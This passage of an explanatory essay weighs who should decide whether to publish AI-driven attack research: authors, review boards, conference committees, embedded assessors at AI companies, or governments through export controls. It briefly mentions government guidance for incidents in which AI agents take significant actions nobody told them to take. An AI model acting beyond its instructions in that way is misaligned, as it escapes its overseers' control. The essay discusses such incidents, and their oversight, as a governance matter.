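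A team that cannot contact the others can still be more cautious. In the model, if one other team has the same result, a team should publish only when its estimate is at least about half a standard deviation above zero. If three others have it, the threshold rises to a full standard deviation. The invented team wouldn't know the exact number, but it could consider whether most other groups able to build the program would publish it. If it expects them to refuse, it should find out why before publishing.

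### When the model fails

The 65% figure assumes that the teams make mistakes independently. Real teams read the same papers and may use the same tests or AI models. If all ten relied on one faulty test and always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a harmful release would be 10%, the same as for a single team. But no team could catch another's mistake, because all ten would make it.

The model also assumes that each team follows only its own judgement. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online post, examines what happens when teams also consider each other's decisions. A team that favours publication can reason that its decision matters only if every other team stays silent. Their silence would suggest that they saw a problem, so perhaps the team should stay silent too. But if every team reasoned like this, nobody would publish, and silence would no longer reveal what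 anyone thought.

The solution in the post is for each team that favours publication to publish only some of the time. With 15 teams that are each right 75% of the time, the probability is about 15%. If harmful and useful results are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, its formulas give these outcomes:

| How the 15 teams decide | Harmful result gets out | Useful result stays secret |
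|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own judgement | 99% | Almost never |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% | 18% |
| They hold a majority vote | 2% | 2% |

When teams consider what the other teams might do, they release fewer harmful results but also leave some useful ones unpublished, while voting reduces both kinds of mistake. Real researchers won't choose at random with exactly the right probability, so the table is mainly a reason for teams to talk to each other.

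Withholding research can also be a mistake. If publication would help defenders, only one of the ten teams has to recognise this for the work to come out, so the curse does no harm. But when every reviewer must approve, adding reviewers can make it more likely that a useful paper will be blocked. With ten independent reviewers, each with a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting the paper, at least one will block it about 65% of the time.

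Another assumption Bostrom and colleagues make, that a release has the same value whoever makes it, is often wrong in security. A team that has spent three months helping a vendor prepare a patch does less harm by publishing than one that publishes without warning. The second release of the same code also matters less than the first.

Another objection is that people who defied their colleagues have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret American documents about the Vietnam War, probably against the wishes of most people with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another online post, supports this objection and notes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting. Examples in computer security include researchers who published flaws to make vendors fix them.

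Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also accept that acting alone is valuable when a group is too cautious or too obedient. So the curse is a reason to seek other opinions before an irreversible release, but it doesn't show that the majority is right.

### Who has the knowledge, the power and the interest

Somebody other than the authors could make or review the decision. Each candidate lacks something:

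| Who decides | Expertise | Power to stop a release | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors | They know the work best | Complete, unless someone else has the result | They need publications |
| A university board | Good on research involving people, often poor on security | It can stop some studies at its own university | The university benefits from grants and publicity |
| A conference committee | Good on security, mixed on ethics | It can reject a paper but cannot keep it off the internet | Members may compete with the authors and publish attacks themselves |
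| Outside assessors in an AI company | Good, with access to internal systems | Usually none, though they can publish criticism | They depend on the company for access |
| A government | Good in its testing institutes, uneven elsewhere | It can use the law | Its own agencies may use exploits |

#### University boards

In the United States, institutional review boards check research that involves people before it starts, when researchers can still change it. But most attack agents run on isolated machines and involve no human participants, so the boards have no reason to look at them. Happe and Cito thought only ten of the 54 papers they examined might have needed any review. One of the ten reported an ethics screening, and none reported a full review by a board.

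The boards can miss even fairly direct harm to people. Researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed changes to Linux, without asking its maintainers for permission, to see whether they would notice. The university's board had decided that the study was not research on people. The people Hantke and colleagues interviewed said that such boards often lack technical knowledge, and many countries don't have them.

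Happe and colleagues suggest giving review boards an explicit duty to judge whether a result could spread the ability to attack. Other researchers have proposed boards shared by several institutions, which would make it easier to find members who understand security. Sharing would also reduce the conflict of interest, because most members would work for a different institution from the authors.

#### Conference committees

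Three of the four leading conferences have a research ethics committee, while CCS leaves ethics review to the people in charge of each subject area. When reviewers flag a paper, one or two committee members read it, question the authors and make a recommendation, but the conference chairs decide. Committee members usually understand the attack much better than a university ethics board would.

However, they see the work only after the researchers have finished it, and they depend on reviewers to notice a problem. One interviewee suggested checking some papers at random. A conference once offered researchers ethics advice before they submitted, but stopped because few people used it. One difficulty for the organisers is that the papers with the most ethical problems often come from authors who don't realise that ethics applies to them.

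A conference excludes reviewers who have worked closely with the authors, but it cannot exclude everyone who works on similar attacks. Reviewers who work on similar attacks might be lenient to protect their own kind of research, or harsh towards a competitor. Another interviewee had seen one leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and a second accept it.

The committee also has limited power to keep an attack secret. USENIX lets authors post their papers online and disclose flaws publicly during review, so the attack may be public before the committee decides. Two interviewees argued that a paper published somewhere less prestigious has almost no impact. That may be true of the authors' careers, but criminals can still download the code wherever it is posted.

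#### Outside assessors inside AI companies

An AI company's staff have a much larger financial interest in a release than most academic authors have in a paper. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists testing before release as one of five main kinds of safeguard, because the results inform the decision to release and the design of other protections. If only the company sees the full results, outsiders have to trust its interpretation.

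One alternative is to place independent assessors inside the company. Researchers at GovAI argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that this lets assessors examine more deeply the risks that depend on internal systems and practices. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

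The right to publish matters because these assessors cannot stop a release themselves, but a critical report can make the release embarrassing, and the company may change its plans to avoid that. However, assessors might worry that criticising too harshly would lose them access. A contract guaranteeing access for several years would reduce this pressure, as would funding from someone other than the company.

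The model suits a company with a few important releases and hundreds of staff. It would be too expensive for a team of four academics, who could get much of the benefit by paying an outside security expert to try the program for a week.

#### Governments and export controls

Unlike the others, governments can compel people. This power is strong but can be indiscriminate. When a US order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, approved defenders lost access too.

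Much official guidance on AI is still voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October by NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), advises AI developers on what to do when agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. The ten practices include notifying the government and sharing information publicly, but no developer has to follow them. The NSA has also had a conflict of interest, because it wrote the attack code that WannaCry and NotPetya later used and so had its own reasons to keep flaws secret.

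Export controls are the main legal restriction aimed directly at offensive tools. The 2013 Wassenaar rules cover "intrusion software", and the European Union's Regulation 2021/821 also lists it as a controlled dual-use good, so a company may need a licence to sell it abroad. Happe and colleagues describe how the controls also affected ordinary research. People may have to send working attack code across a border when they report a flaw to a foreign vendor or take part in an international scheme that pays for such reports.

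Researchers and large software companies protested the rules from 2015 to 2017. The United States declined to adopt them as originally written, and the Wassenaar states narrowed them to protect legitimate security work. This illustrates why the people who write a rule need to understand the research. The first version could have delayed reports to vendors, while criminals would not have applied for licences anyway.

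Even the narrower rules fit publication decisions badly, because the Wassenaar controls do not cover software that is already in the public domain. The invented team might need a licence to give its unpublished program to five approved testers abroad. If it instead posted the program online for anyone to download, the export rules might no longer apply to later copies, although the Dutch government's treatment of the bird flu paper suggests that the first transfer could still be a problem. A team that wants to use gated access should therefore get legal advice before choosing its testers, because this could break the law even though it is safer than posting the program publicly.
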